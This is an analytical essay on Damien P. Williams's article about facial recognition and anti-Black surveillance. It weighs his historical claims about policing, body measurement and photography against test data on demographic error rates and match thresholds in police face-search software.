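# Damien P. Williams's "Fitting the Description": facial recognition and anti-Black surveillance

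## The article and the technology it is about

Damien Patrick Williams's *Fitting the description* (2020) is a ten-page article about facial recognition and the surveillance of Black people, mainly in the United States. Facial recognition software compares an image of a face with stored images, either to confirm a person's identity or to find out who they are. Williams argues that the technology grew out of a long history of measuring, photographing and policing Black people, and that better training data (the face images from which the software learns to tell people apart) would not make it just. He published the article in the *Journal of Responsible Innovation*, whose authors mostly study how to steer new technology well. He opens by asking whether some technologies should exist at all, which is an awkward question for that journal's readers.

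Williams was then a doctoral candidate at Virginia Tech in science and technology studies (STS), which examines how science, technology and society shape one another. He writes on his student page, *Damien Patrick Williams*, that he took degrees in philosophy and religious studies at Georgia State University and worked for several years as an adjunct and independent researcher. Conversations with Langdon Winner, a philosopher of technology, and two other scholars then persuaded him that he might belong in STS. He finished his doctorate in 2022 and is now an assistant professor of philosophy and data science at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte. His staff page there, *Damien Williams*, describes his subject as how human values and beliefs affect technologies such as algorithms.

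The Journal of Responsible Innovation received the article on 20 July 2020, accepted it on 28 September and put it online on 18 October. It belongs to a special issue on public engagement and unequal power, which Shannon Conley and Emily York edited and introduced in *Public engagement in contested political contexts* (2020). The issue holds three research articles and six shorter "perspectives", including Williams's. The journal asks for perspectives of about 2,000 words that offer opinion, summary or review, and research articles of 6,000 to 10,000 words that report an original investigation. Williams accordingly presents no new data. He covers about four centuries in a few pages and often gives a large historical claim one sentence and a citation, so his case depends heavily on the works he cites and the inferences he draws between them.

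The title refers to what a police officer may say when stopping someone, that the person "fits the description" of a suspect. If the description is little more than "young Black man", a great many people fit it. Williams calls this "a phrase used by racist cops everywhere" to justify harassment. He uses it when discussing an IBM system, developed with the help of New York police surveillance, that let users search for people by skin colour. He suggests that software that distinguishes poorly between Black faces has the same effect as a vague description, because it groups many people together and makes each of them a possible suspect.

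Williams argues that policing and imaging technology in the United States carry racist assumptions, citing slave patrols, the measurement of Black bodies and photographic film that manufacturers designed around white skin. He says facial recognition inherits those assumptions through the images that go into it, cameras that render dark skin less well, and decisions about whom the police watch. In his view, adding more Black faces to the training data would not remove the assumptions, because the systems would still mostly operate within "a framework of racialized and gendered carceral justice" ("carceral" means to do with policing, prisons and punishment). He concludes that some technologies are "unjust at their core" and that nobody can responsibly innovate on them.

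Williams's claim about training data concerns what police do with facial recognition, so making the software more accurate does not address it. This separates him from critics who mainly want the software to work better.

Williams writes that responsible innovation on such technologies would first need "a fundamental reckoning with and reconfiguration of" the unjust societies that build them. Read literally, this allows that a different society might build the same software justly. Yet near the start of *Fitting the description* he calls some technologies "inherently unjust", which seems to rule this out. He applies the argument to facial recognition, predictive policing (software that forecasts where crime will occur or who will commit it) and biometrics (the measurement of bodies to identify people). In the abstract he also says that discussions of fairness tend to leave marginalized people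 to prove that they are marginalized, when researchers could treat their experience as knowledge and put them in a position to change things. He develops this point only lightly in the rest of the article.

### Responsible innovation

Responsible innovation is an approach to research and policy that tries to steer technology while it is still taking shape. In *Responsible innovation scholarship*, a review of the journal's first ten years, its editors call the idea "underdetermined, contested, and encompassing" and list dozens of frameworks that their contributors have used. Probably the best known is the one Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten set out in 2013, which has four dimensions.

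Anticipation means thinking ahead about what a technology may do, including effects its makers do not intend. Inclusion means involving the people the technology will affect. Reflexivity means "holding a mirror up to one's own activities, commitments and assumptions", a phrase Conley and York quote from the 2013 paper. Responsiveness means changing course based on what the other three reveal.

Suppose a firm is developing a face search for the police and takes the four dimensions seriously. Its staff anticipate wrongful arrests, meet with Black residents, and question their own assumption that a collection of mugshots is a neutral record of who commits crime. In response, they retrain the software and write stricter rules for its use. All of that may be worth doing, but the police still end up with a face search, if a somewhat better one. The firm has considered at length how to build it,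 but may never have considered whether to, or may have done so only after spending the money.

The four dimensions allow a firm to drop a project because of what it has learned, and Conley and York accept that abandonment may sometimes be the only responsible course. Williams goes further. He asks whether a project should go ahead before the process even begins, and he doubts that the process could answer that question. Where prejudice has shaped which technologies governments fund and for what purposes, he writes, "no model of innovation within the field can overcome it". If he is right about facial recognition, consultation and careful design could even do harm by making an unjust project look well considered.

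### How facial recognition works

*Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, divides the software into three parts. A detector finds a face in an image, then typically straightens it, crops it and shrinks it to a square, often 112 pixels on each side, which is too small to show hairs or skin pores. A feature extractor, now a neural network with many layers, turns the square into a list of numbers called a template. A comparator takes two templates and produces a similarity score, often from 0 to 1. The software needs a score because light, expression, age and the angle of the head make every photograph of a face different.

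Developers train the network on tens of thousands to tens of millions of pictures of many different people. They adjust it until it tends to give a high score to two photographs of the same person and a low score to photographs of different people. In 2014, for example, researchers at Facebook trained a network on 4,030 people, with 800 to 1,200 photographs of each, and greatly improved on earlier results.

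Detecting a face, recognizing whose it is, and inferring a trait such as skin colour are different tasks, and Williams moves between all three. The Hewlett-Packard camera he describes failed to follow Black faces because of a fault in detection or tracking, and the IBM tool from which he takes his title sorted people by appearance without identifying them. These cases may support his account of whom designers had in mind, but they are weaker evidence of how often police using facial recognition identify the wrong person.

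Recognition takes two forms. When a phone unlocks for its owner, it makes a one-to-one check, comparing the face in front of the camera with the one enrolled face. In the words of the National Academies, this check answers the question "Are you who you claim to be?" A detective with a picture of an unknown suspect needs a one-to-many search, which compares the picture with every image in a gallery. The gallery is a stored set of images, such as police mugshots or driver's licence photographs. Most of the people in it have nothing to do with the case, and they usually won't know that the search took place.

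A one-to-many search also has many more chances of error. Let *f* be the probability that a single comparison produces a false match, in which the software links a face to the wrong person. If the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false match in a gallery of *N* images would be 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*. With *f* at one in a million, a stranger would almost never unlock someone else's phone, but a search of 180,000 images would produce at least one false match about 16 per cent of the time. Real comparisons are not independent, so the calculation is only illustrative, but it shows why we can infer little about police searches from good performance on phones.

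Williams seems to confuse training data with the gallery when he writes that most facial recognition systems "are trained on mugshot databases". According to the National Academies, developers usually train their models in their own laboratories and rarely on data from the place where the system will operate. In a police search, mugshots matter chiefly as the gallery. This correction changes Williams's argument but doesn't refute it. If police have arrested Black people disproportionately, a mugshot gallery will contain too many of them, and each of those people risks a false match in every search, regardless of the training data.

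### Setting the threshold

The software reports a match when the similarity score for two pictures is above a threshold, which somebody has to choose. The score alone does not establish whether the pictures show the same person. Lowering the threshold produces more false matches, while raising it produces more missed matches, in which the software fails to link two images of the same person.

The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, measured this in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). It tested the Cognitec software that searches the UK's Police National Database, using photographs of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. The software searched for them in a gallery of roughly 180,000 images, nearly all of them police custody photographs. The person was in the gallery for 3,513 searches and absent for another 3,914.

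With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, but it will also offer candidates for someone who is not in the gallery. At a threshold of 0.9 there were no such false matches, but the share of people the software correctly found fell to 91.9 per cent. At 0.8 false matches appeared, and they were more common in some groups than in others. A difference in error rates between groups, for instance by race or sex, is called a demographic differential.

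Better software can reduce the trade-off. In a companion study, *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office* (2025), the laboratory used the same photographs to test a product by the firm Idemia that gives scores in the thousands.

| Threshold | False matches, when the person was not in the gallery | Missed matches, when the person was in the gallery |
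|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 5% of searches | none |
| 3500 | none | none |
| 7727 | none | 5% of searches |

Any threshold between 3052 and 3981 gave no errors of either kind. But the photographs were mostly clear and well posed, and the National Physical Laboratory cautions that scores shift with image quality and that police may therefore need to reset the threshold for a different use. With a blurred still from a shop camera, the scores for the right person and for strangers may well overlap, and then every threshold produces some errors.

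Also, not every police search has a threshold. NIST, the US standards agency, which tests this software, distinguishes investigative searches, where the threshold is zero, from applications that should return only strong matches. In an investigative search, the software returns a ranked list of candidates whether or not the right person is among them, and an officer has to judge whether any of them is the suspect. An arrest resulting from a false match therefore involves at least two mistakes, one by the software and one by a person.

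### Repair, restriction and refusal

People who accept this technical account still disagree about what to do with the technology. Advocates of repair argue that face searches help solve crimes and find missing people, and that false matches and differences in error rates between demographic groups are faults that engineers can measure and reduce. They would let police use software that has passed independent tests on every group, provided it is set to a suitable match threshold and trained staff check the results.

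Advocates of restriction argue that accuracy is not enough, because even a system that never made a mistake could be what the National Academies call "a powerful tool for pervasive surveillance". They want legislatures and courts to decide who may run a search, for what purpose and on what evidence, and to prohibit uses whose benefits do not justify the intrusion.

Of the positions on facial recognition, refusal is the closest to Williams's own. Its advocates hold that the technology extends an already unjust system of watching and punishing people, and that neither better software nor legal safeguards would correct that injustice. They want companies to stop building the technology and public bodies to stop using it, and they would put the effort into changing the institutions that wanted it.

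## The historical argument from policing, body measurement and photography

Williams bases his case against facial recognition on the histories of policing, the measurement of Black bodies, photography and state surveillance. He covers them quickly and gets a number of details wrong. Some of the mistakes don't weaken his argument, and in one case the accurate history would have supported it better.

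### Slave patrols and the police

In *Fitting the description*, Williams describes American policing as a model for recovering lost or stolen property and punishing whoever took it. Until the later nineteenth century, he adds, the property and the culprit were the same person, an enslaved African who had escaped. He sees predictive policing as an extension of this model.

The slave patrols existed and did roughly what Williams says. Gary Potter, whose history of policing Williams cites, dates the first formal patrol to the Carolina colonies in 1704. Patrollers caught runaways, used terror to deter revolts and punished people who broke plantation rules. But Potter traces only Southern policing to the patrols. He writes that American policing in general closely followed England's. Boston had a night watch from 1636 and a municipal police force from 1838, and New York set up a force in 1845.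 In Potter's view, merchants backed these forces because they wanted orderly workers and streets, and wanted the public to pay for the policing.

Another of Williams's sources, a web page from the National Law Enforcement Officers Memorial Fund, likewise treats English practice as the foundation and slave patrols as "another significant origin". According to Brown (2020), in *Policing in American History*, northern cities followed London's model, early policing in the South took the form of slave patrols, and vigilantes were common on the frontier. Brown argues that these traditions later blended.

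Williams turns a regional history into a national one. This would refute a claim that every American police force descends from slave catchers, but it does much less to weaken a claim about how the police have treated Black people. Even Lima (2026), who argues against the slave-patrol thesis in *The Past and Future of American Policing*, accepts that the patrols evolved into southern policing under segregation. He denies that northern forces modeled themselves on the patrols, but grants that those forces often met Black migrants with suspicion and brutality. Bunk's *The Invention of the Police* goes further than Williams and suggests that slavery also influenced the English model. Patrick Colquhoun, an early advocate of a London police force, had lived in Virginia and owned shares in Jamaican plantations, but his knowledge of slave patrols doesn't show that he copied them.

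Williams cites psychological research as evidence that old assumptions about Black people survive. In *The Essence of Innocence* (2014), Goff, Jackson and colleagues showed 59 students, nearly all of them white, photographs of boys aged 10 to 17, each paired with a crime the boy had supposedly committed. Each student saw boys of only one race. When the crime was a felony, the students overestimated the boys' ages by an average of 4.53 years for Black boys, 2.57 for white boys and 2.42 for Latino boys. Race made no clear difference for lesser crimes.

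The researchers then repeated the experiment with 60 officers from a large urban police department. The officers overestimated the ages of Black felony suspects by 4.59 years and underestimated the ages of white felony suspects by 0.86 years. At that rate, an officer would mistake a Black boy aged thirteen and a half for an adult. Williams connects the finding to Tamir Rice, a 12-year-old whom a Cleveland police officer shot dead in 2014 within two seconds of arriving. The police said they had not known he was a child.

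Williams overstates the result when he writes that people "almost always" see Black people as older and more imposing than white people of similar height and build. Goff and colleagues tested estimates of boys' ages, with roughly 20 people judging each race, and did not test height or build. Williams gives no source for his remark about Black girls, but research from the Georgetown Law Center on Poverty and Inequality gives it some support. The center found that adults see Black girls as less innocent and more adult-like than white girls, especially between the ages of 5 and 14.

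Goff and colleagues also gave officers a timed sorting test and compared the results with the officers' personnel files. Officers who more readily associated Black people with apes had used more force against Black children relative to other children. This is a correlation, and PsyPost's *Black boys viewed as older, less innocent than whites, research finds* reports that the researchers acknowledged bad encounters might have produced the association. The work is relevant to facial recognition because an officer often has to judge the candidates a search returns. But nobody in these experiments compared two faces, so the results don't measure how often race leads an officer to accept a wrong match.

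### Turning bodies into data

Williams traces the measurement of Black bodies back to the weighing and inspection of captives for the Atlantic slave trade. His argument owes much to Simone Browne's book *Dark Matters* (2015), although he cites it only near the end of his article. According to Jefferson's summary in *Information Technology, Surveillance, and Race in the US* (2022), Browne follows techniques of racial surveillance from slave ships through auction records and identity papers to the present. She also discusses branding as an early means of identification, and eighteenth-century New York laws that made enslaved people carry lanterns after dark. The lantern laws show that northern cities, too, had rules for watching Black people long before they had police departments.

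Williams lists physiognomy, phrenology and spirometry as "seventeenth and eighteenth century innovations". Physiognomy, the reading of character from the face, is ancient, though it was widely revived in the 1770s. Franz Joseph Gall began developing phrenology, which reads character from the shape of the skull, only in the 1790s, and it was most popular in the nineteenth century. John Hutchinson introduced his spirometer, which measures how much air a person can breathe out, in the 1840s. Williams's argument does not depend on these dates.

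Williams makes a worse mistake about Saartjie Baartman. He writes that early gynaecologists performed most of their studies on her, without her consent, and tested speculums and other instruments on her. Baartman was a Khoikhoi woman from southern Africa whom showmen exhibited in Britain and France as the "Hottentot Venus". She died in Paris in 1815, and the anatomist Georges Cuvier then dissected her body. Williams seems to have merged her story with that of the women on whom J. Marion Sims operated in Alabama some thirty years later.

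In the summer of 1845, Sims wrote to plantation owners asking for enslaved women with fistulas (openings between the vagina and the bladder or rectum that can follow a difficult birth). *Honoring the enslaved African American foremothers of modern women's health* names three of the women who came to his hospital, Anarcha (19), Betsey (18) and Lucy (17). Sims operated on them repeatedly without anaesthetic, and developed a speculum that still bears his name.

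This error weakens the history because it leaves Anarcha, Betsey and Lucy out of an article about valuing what marginalized people have gone through. It does less harm to the argument, since the true story supports it. According to *The Legacy of James Marion Sims*, buyers and owners priced enslaved people by their "soundness", meaning their capacity to work and bear children, and a fistula made a woman unsound. A medical judgement about a Black woman's body therefore directly affected her price, which is a much clearer case of turning bodies into data than the one Williams gives.

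The link between these measurements and software is harder to establish. Williams says the results became data that people have since fed into algorithms and used to train technical systems. He cites a study by Kelly Hoffman and colleagues, which found that white medical students and trainee doctors held false beliefs about Black bodies and that these beliefs affected how they judged pain. The study shows that old ideas persist, but it isn't about training data. Another book he cites, Lundy Braun's history of the spirometer, offers a better example. Braun describes how manufacturers programmed modern spirometers to expect smaller lungs in Black patients, a supposed difference that nineteenth-century doctors had used to defend slavery. In that case an old racial measurement did end up in a machine, though not one that analyses faces.

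Jefferson's review suggests a historical route more closely tied to policing. In the 1880s and 1890s, social scientists compiled statistics on crime, health and education by race and used them to argue that Black people were inferior. Officials in northern cities could then cite these figures to justify profiling and segregation. In the 1960s, the federal government built a national computer network of criminal records. Williams needs this intermediate history for his argument but leaves out nearly all of it.

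Vareschi (2025), in *Facial Recognition and Eighteenth-Century Afterlives*, links physiognomy to facial recognition more directly through Clearview AI, a company that sells police a tool for searching faces in images taken from social media. Charles Johnson, who was involved in the company's beginnings, recalled discussing physiognomy with its founder, Hoan Ton-That, in 2016, and said that many of the ideas behind the company came from those conversations. This is one man's recollection of what interested the founders. Clearview's software tries to identify people rather than judge their character from their faces, as physiognomists claim to do. Software that claims to detect criminality in a photograph of a face is closer to physiognomy, and Williams cites a 2016 attempt to do this. Vareschi also argues that eighteenth-century artists and philosophers made white faces the standard of beauty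 and reduced the face to abstract lines, and that both habits survive in facial recognition. His one-page abstract does not establish whether engineers inherited the use of lines or simply found geometry useful.

### Film, cameras and white skin

Williams argues that photography developed around white skin because the early customers were mostly well-off white people. He writes that from the 1950s Kodak used the Shirley card, a picture of a white woman named Shirley, as its standard for skin. This is broadly right, but he says the card set the tone on which a camera should focus, when in fact printing laboratories used it to check the colours in their prints.

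Williams goes too far when he says that photographers could not reliably picture dark-skinned people until the industry had learned to photograph dark wood and dark horses. The abolitionist Frederick Douglass sat for about 160 photographs in the nineteenth century, and many are superb portraits, so photographers could picture dark skin well if they took care over light and exposure. The problem was the defaults, especially when a dark face and a pale one shared the frame. Former Kodak staff told Lorna Roth, whose research Williams relies on here, that makers of chocolate and wooden furniture had done much to get the film improved because it rendered their products badly. If so, how long the fault lasted depended on whose complaints Kodak noticed, which is close to Williams's argument.

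Williams also credits Spike Lee and Jean-Luc Godard with developing new techniques because they mainly wanted to film Black people. That describes Lee fairly well but not Godard, whose films have mostly white casts, though the error doesn't weaken Williams's argument. Godard is relevant because he reportedly refused to use Kodak film in Mozambique in the 1970s, calling it racist.

Williams uses a Hewlett-Packard camera to connect the history of film to software. In 2009 two colleagues at a shop posted a video in which the camera followed a white woman's face around the screen but not a Black man's. Browne discusses the same video in *Dark Matters* as an example of designers treating white skin as the norm. The company said its software relied on contrast between the eyes and the cheeks and could work less well in poor light. Williams attributes the failure to the training of digital cameras,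 which he says rests on choices going back to the 1950s. If he means that Kodak's colour standards passed into face-tracking software, he gives no evidence for it, and it's hard to see how they could have.

Williams (2019) gives a more plausible explanation in *Any Sufficiently Advanced Neglect is Indistinguishable from Malice*, a talk that covers much of the same ground. Engineers learned an accepted way of making pictures, built it into new tools without asking whom it failed, and didn't listen when people warned them. They could exclude Black people this way without wanting to. On this account, the failures of the film and the camera have a similar cause, and neither need descend from the other. But this history also gives refusal the least support, because advocates of repair could accept all of it. Kodak eventually improved its film, and a company that tests its cameras on Black faces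 can improve those too.

### From COINTELPRO to IBM

COINTELPRO was a secret FBI programme to spy on and sabotage political groups. Williams presents it as an operation of the 1960s and 1970s against the Black civil rights movement, from Martin Luther King to the Black Panthers, and traces it to a belief that Black people are inherently violent. Race can't explain the whole programme, however. The FBI began it in 1956 against the Communist Party and later used it against the Ku Klux Klan and the anti-war left as well. It justified its wiretaps on King by pointing to advisers it suspected of communism.

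The assumption Williams describes seems to explain much of the FBI's treatment of Black organizations. In August 1967 the FBI opened a separate operation against these groups and told its offices to counter their "propensity for violence". One target was Martin Luther King's Southern Christian Leadership Conference, which preached non-violence. That choice is hard to understand without something like the assumption Williams describes.

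Williams then moves forward about half a century to IBM. Type Investigations' *IBM Used NYPD Surveillance Footage to Develop Technology* (2018) revealed that the company had used footage from New York police cameras to develop software that could search for people by hair colour, facial hair and skin tone. A few counterterrorism officers had a test version from 2012. The police say that they told testers not to use the skin-tone feature, tried the software on fewer than fifty cameras and stopped using it in 2016. They also say that they turned down a version that searched by ethnicity, and that they know of no arrest in which the software played a part.

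Rick Kjeldsen, who worked on the software at IBM, said it was misleading to claim that the police had simply tested and rejected these features. "No company is going to spend money where there's not customer interest," he said. IBM sold the product elsewhere. Campus police at California State University, Northridge, said such searches had helped them trace two suspects in a sexual assault. Williams does not weigh this benefit. He also doesn't mention that IBM later withdrew the product, although Type Investigations' *IBM Withdraws Video Analytics Surveillance Product Following Media Scrutiny* (2019) reported the withdrawal a year before he submitted his article.

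Williams calls the system "multi-billion-dollar", but the New York project on which IBM was a subcontractor was worth $60.7 million over six years. A more serious problem is his claim that the system works "precisely because it sees Black people less well", which nothing in the investigation supports. Software must detect skin tone to sort people by it, and the danger is that it may detect little else. Jerome Greco, a lawyer at the Legal Aid Society, gave a hypothetical example that makes the point of Williams's title better than Williams does. Officers search for a "young black male in a hoodie", stop a man a few blocks from the crime and tell him that he matched the description. The man could be in trouble even if the software had worked perfectly.

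### Does a bad origin make a present wrong?

Even if Williams has every detail right, a critic could object that the origin of a thing doesn't show that using it now is wrong. Doctors still use Sims's speculum, and hardly anyone thinks they should stop because of how he developed it. Hsiao makes a similar objection about the police in *Did American Police Originate from Slave Patrols?* (2023). He argues that the fact that slave patrols came before modern police does not show that the patrols produced them, and that unjust enforcement in the past is no reason to give up enforcing the law.

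Williams's best reply is that his argument depends on continuity, not on the technology's origin. It depends on whether the same assumptions about whom to watch still guide who pays for the technology, how engineers design it and where the police use it. By that standard the speculum is a poor comparison, because doctors now use it with their patients' consent and for their benefit. Hsiao's claim that southern police enforced segregation simply because it was the law also helps Williams. If the police enforce whatever order they find, a better search tool will strengthen that order, whether or not it is just.

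Such continuity could escape notice because, as Ruha Benjamin argues in *Race After Technology* (2019), new technologies can reproduce old inequalities while seeming more objective than the openly racist practices they replace. Williams cites Benjamin and Browne together to support the conclusion that we must ask whether to use these systems at all. Their work makes continuity plausible, but showing it in a particular technology requires evidence about that technology.

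The evidence is best for policing. Brown cites a 2011 analysis of about forty studies, which found that minority suspects were 30 per cent more likely to be arrested than white ones, after allowing for the offence and the suspect's behaviour. That figure would count against giving the police facial recognition searches regardless of what patrollers did in 1704. I think Williams's history is useful mainly because it makes reform look less promising. If unfair policing has outlasted slavery, legal segregation and several rounds of professional reform, we should be slower to assume that the next set of rules will remove it.

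Williams asserts that prejudice influences what governments pay for, but he gives no example involving facial recognition and never traces the software's development. He could have pointed to FERET, the programme that did much to make facial recognition practical in the 1990s. The Defense Department's counterdrug office sponsored it at a time when the war on drugs was sending Black Americans to prison in very disproportionate numbers. But Kjeldsen says that after the attacks of September 2001 both the money and the customers for IBM's video research came from security, and the people most likely to fall under suspicion then were Muslims. The funding fits a long habit of watching whichever groups the authorities fear. Black Americans have been among those groups throughout, but anti-Black prejudice alone doesn't explain who paid for the technology.

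## What more accurate facial recognition would and would not change

Williams gives a technical reason to expect facial recognition to harm Black people. In *Fitting the Description*, he says that developers train most systems on mugshots, which overrepresent Black people, and that cameras and imaging software capture Black faces less well. Facial recognition is therefore worst at telling apart the people police are most likely to use it on.

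The claim that developers train facial recognition on mugshots is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that the software tells Black faces apart poorly. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, software can make more false matches for a group when the training data contain too few of its faces. Mugshots would supply plenty of Black faces, so software trained on them ought to tell those faces apart well. But mugshots mostly serve as the gallery that police search, which resolves the contradiction. A developer can train software on mostly white faces and sell it to a force that searches a disproportionately Black gallery.

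Companies rarely disclose what data they trained a police system on. Academic datasets have relied heavily on photographs of celebrities and pictures from photo-sharing sites, and Buolamwini (2019) told Congress about a photo-storage app that had trained facial recognition on its customers' private pictures. The use of mugshots as search galleries is much better documented. British police run about 25,000 searches a month against some 19 million custody photographs, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). American galleries often include driver's licence photographs too, and Najibi reports an estimate that by 2016 police networks held pictures of over 117 million adults, almost half the adult population.

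Williams also conflates missed matches with false matches. NIST says that underexposed photographs of dark-skinned faces cause more missed matches, while false matches occur even in excellent photographs, mainly because some faces look alike. A bad camera is therefore more likely to make a system miss a Black suspect than wrongly match a Black stranger. The exception is a search with no similarity threshold, which lists strangers however weakly they match.

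### Two tests from 2018

Williams bases his claim about Black faces on *Gender Shades*, by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They collected 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries and classified each person's skin as darker or lighter. They used products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese firm Face++ to label each face male or female. The products mislabelled between 20.8 and 34.7 per cent of the darker-skinned women, and at most 0.8 per cent of the lighter-skinned men.

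None of the products had to identify anyone, so these figures don't measure how often a police search names the wrong person. Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of ‘bias’ in facial biometrics* notes that NIST urged caution about drawing conclusions from such studies. But *Gender Shades* did embarrass the companies into improving their products. When Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji repeated the test on newer versions, Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 20.8 to 1.5 per cent, and IBM's from 34.7 to 17 per cent.

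In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested identification by using Amazon's Rekognition to compare all 535 members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs. The software matched 28 of them to somebody else's mugshot. People of colour made up about a fifth of Congress but nearly two fifths of the false matches. Amazon replied that the ACLU had left the confidence threshold at its default of 80 per cent, and that police should use 99. The company said it had repeated the search at 99 per cent against more than 850,000 faces and found no false matches.

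Amazon's reply is a good answer about what the software could do, but a weaker one about how police used it, because nothing forced customers to change the default threshold. In 2019, the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, then Amazon's best-known police customer, said it used no threshold.

### What newer tests show

NIST published a much larger test in 2019, covering 189 algorithms from 99 developers. Scientific American reported that many were 10 to 100 times more likely to misidentify a Black or East Asian face than a white one. The gap now depends heavily on which product a police force buys. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) includes an example in which searches for West African women produced false matches about 19 times as often as searches for eastern European women. In another example, no group's rate was more than three times that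 of eastern European women.

NIST warns that these ratios depend partly on the make-up of its gallery, since a group with more faces in it offers more chances of a false match. But the gallery held only 10,675 West African women, compared with 27,994 women from eastern Europe, so its make-up can't explain the 19-fold gap and probably makes the gap look smaller than it is.

In Britain, the National Physical Laboratory found large differences in the Cognitec software that police now use. The table gives its results at two thresholds.

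| Group | False matches at 0.8, when the person was not in the gallery | Correctly found at 0.9, when the person was in the gallery |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | 9.9% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 83.0% |
| Asian women | 3.0% | 96.9% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 99.0% |
| White women | 0.1% | 92.1% |
| White men | 0.0% | 90.5% |

At the lower threshold, Black women had by far the most false matches, while Black men had hardly any. At the higher threshold, nobody had a false match, but the software missed Black people more often than white people.

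The Home Office and the police chiefs' council have refused to say which threshold the police use, but the Home Office says the software returns the right person in over 99 per cent of searches at that threshold. In the laboratory's test, the figure was 99.0 per cent at a threshold of 0.8 and 97.4 per cent at 0.85, which suggests that police use 0.8 or lower. At a threshold of 0.7, searches for Black women who were not in the gallery produced a false match 71.6 per cent of the time, compared with 8.4 per cent for white men.

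The replacement, made by Idemia, did far better. The National Physical Laboratory found a range of thresholds at which it made no errors for anyone, and no significant racial difference in false matches even at a setting loose enough to produce them in 5 per cent of searches. The result for live cameras, which compare passers-by with a watchlist, is harder to interpret. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), differences between groups were not significant at a threshold of 55, but at 50 they were large enough for the laboratory to judge the software inequitable. At 55, only three volunteers, one Asian and two Black, set off a false alert, even with a watchlist of 180,000. Three cases are too few to show whether the software is biased at that threshold.

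### The case for repair

These results make a strong case for better software, and police forces can gain a lot by updating theirs. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that Cognitec's false match rate for its worst-served group, West African women aged 65 and over, fell from 1.9 to 0.5 per cent between 2018 and 2024. Fewer false matches should mean fewer wrongful arrests, which would keep some people out of jail even before society becomes fairer.

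Police without facial recognition would also make mistakes. They would often rely on witnesses, who are unreliable, particularly with faces of another race. According to the Innocence Project, mistaken eyewitnesses contributed to about 69 per cent of the more than 375 American convictions that DNA evidence later overturned. If software makes fewer mistakes than witnesses, banning it could leave more innocent Black people in prison.

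The comparison is less favourable when the police use both facial recognition and an eyewitness. A search picks out the people in the gallery who look most like the suspect, so a witness who then sees one of them faces an unusually hard choice. New York police arrested Trevis Williams in April 2025 after a search produced his photograph and the victim picked him out. Her identification was not an independent check on the software, because the software had selected his photograph. Williams was about eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she had described, and his phone's location records put him miles away.

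Police may also reject a fix that gives them fewer leads. After the laboratory reported the bias in September 2024, British police chiefs raised the threshold, and the share of searches that gave a possible match fell from 56 to 14 per cent. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the chiefs reversed the decision the next month because forces complained. It is unknown how many of the lost leads were correct. Even a threshold of 0.9 missed only about 8 per cent of correct matches on the laboratory's clear photographs. Either real police images are much worse than the laboratory's, or many of the lost leads were pictures of the wrong person.

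This shows that buying good software is only part of the repair, because somebody must also keep it at a fair setting when doing so is inconvenient. It does not show that police would reject software that is both fairer and more productive. The Home Office has bought the Idemia product, and Essex Police paused its live cameras after finding possible accuracy and bias risks, as the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) reports.

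### Equal error rates and unequal searches

Williams's main objection would apply even to software that worked equally well on everyone, because he thinks police would still search mainly for the same people as they do now.

Suppose two groups, A and B, are the same size. Each year police run 100 searches for suspects from A and 500 for suspects from B. Of the searches for A, 90 per cent find the right person and 2 per cent name a wrong one. For B the figures are 50 and 10 per cent. The remaining searches find nobody. A developer then improves the software until B's rates equal A's.

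| | Group A | Group B before repair | Group B after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches | 100 | 500 | 500 |
| Correct matches | 90 | 250 | 450 |
| False matches | 2 | 50 | 10 |

The number of false matches is the number of searches multiplied by the false match rate. At first B has 25 times as many false matches as A, because police search for B five times as often and the software errs five times as often in those searches. Making the software equally accurate for both cuts B's false matches from 50 to 10. That is a large benefit, but B still has five times as many as A because police still search for B five times as often.

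Repair also raises B's correct matches from 250 to 450. Williams would probably count this as a further harm, but whether it is one depends on what the police are investigating. B gains from the extra 200 matches if the police are searching for murderers whose victims mostly belong to B. But if they are searching for people who attended a protest or carried a little cannabis, the extra matches let them punish B more efficiently.

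Better software may encourage more searching, too. At the improved rate, B's false matches would return to 50 if police ran 2,500 searches for it. That would be a big increase, but the Home Office says it commissioned its tests "alongside work to significantly increase facial recognition (FR) searching".

### Who gets searched and who gets arrested

Records from two American cities suggest that police run facial recognition searches disproportionately for Black suspects. Detroit is about 78 per cent Black, but 68 of the 70 searches its police ran in roughly the first half of 2020 were for Black suspects. In New Orleans, which is a little under 60 per cent Black, records that Politico obtained show 15 searches from late 2022 to mid-2023, nearly all for Black suspects. Six of those searches produced a match, three of the matches were wrong, and police made one arrest.

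These numbers are small, and a city's population isn't the ideal comparison, because police search for whoever appears in the footage of a crime. By 2020 Detroit allowed searches only for violent crimes and home invasions, and the victims of those crimes there are also mostly Black. The records don't prove that officers chose their searches unfairly, but they do mean that software that was equally accurate for every race would still have made nearly all its mistakes in Detroit about Black people.

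The National Physical Laboratory looked at the same question by reweighting its results for searches in which the suspect was not in the gallery, so that any top candidate was wrong. At the loose threshold of 0.7, Black men would make up 5 per cent of these wrong candidates if the demographic mix of people searched for matched the census, and 16 per cent if it matched arrests. The laboratory concludes that who is searched for can affect fairness more than the software's bias does.

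That holds for Black men, but not for Black people as a whole. If searches matched the census, Black people would be about 4 per cent of those searched for and 20 per cent of the wrong candidates. If searches matched arrest figures instead, their share of the wrong candidates would rise only to 25 per cent. At this setting, the software's own bias causes most of the disparity, largely because it performs so badly on Black women. The test gallery held equal numbers of Asian, Black and white people, so the proportions in a real search would differ.

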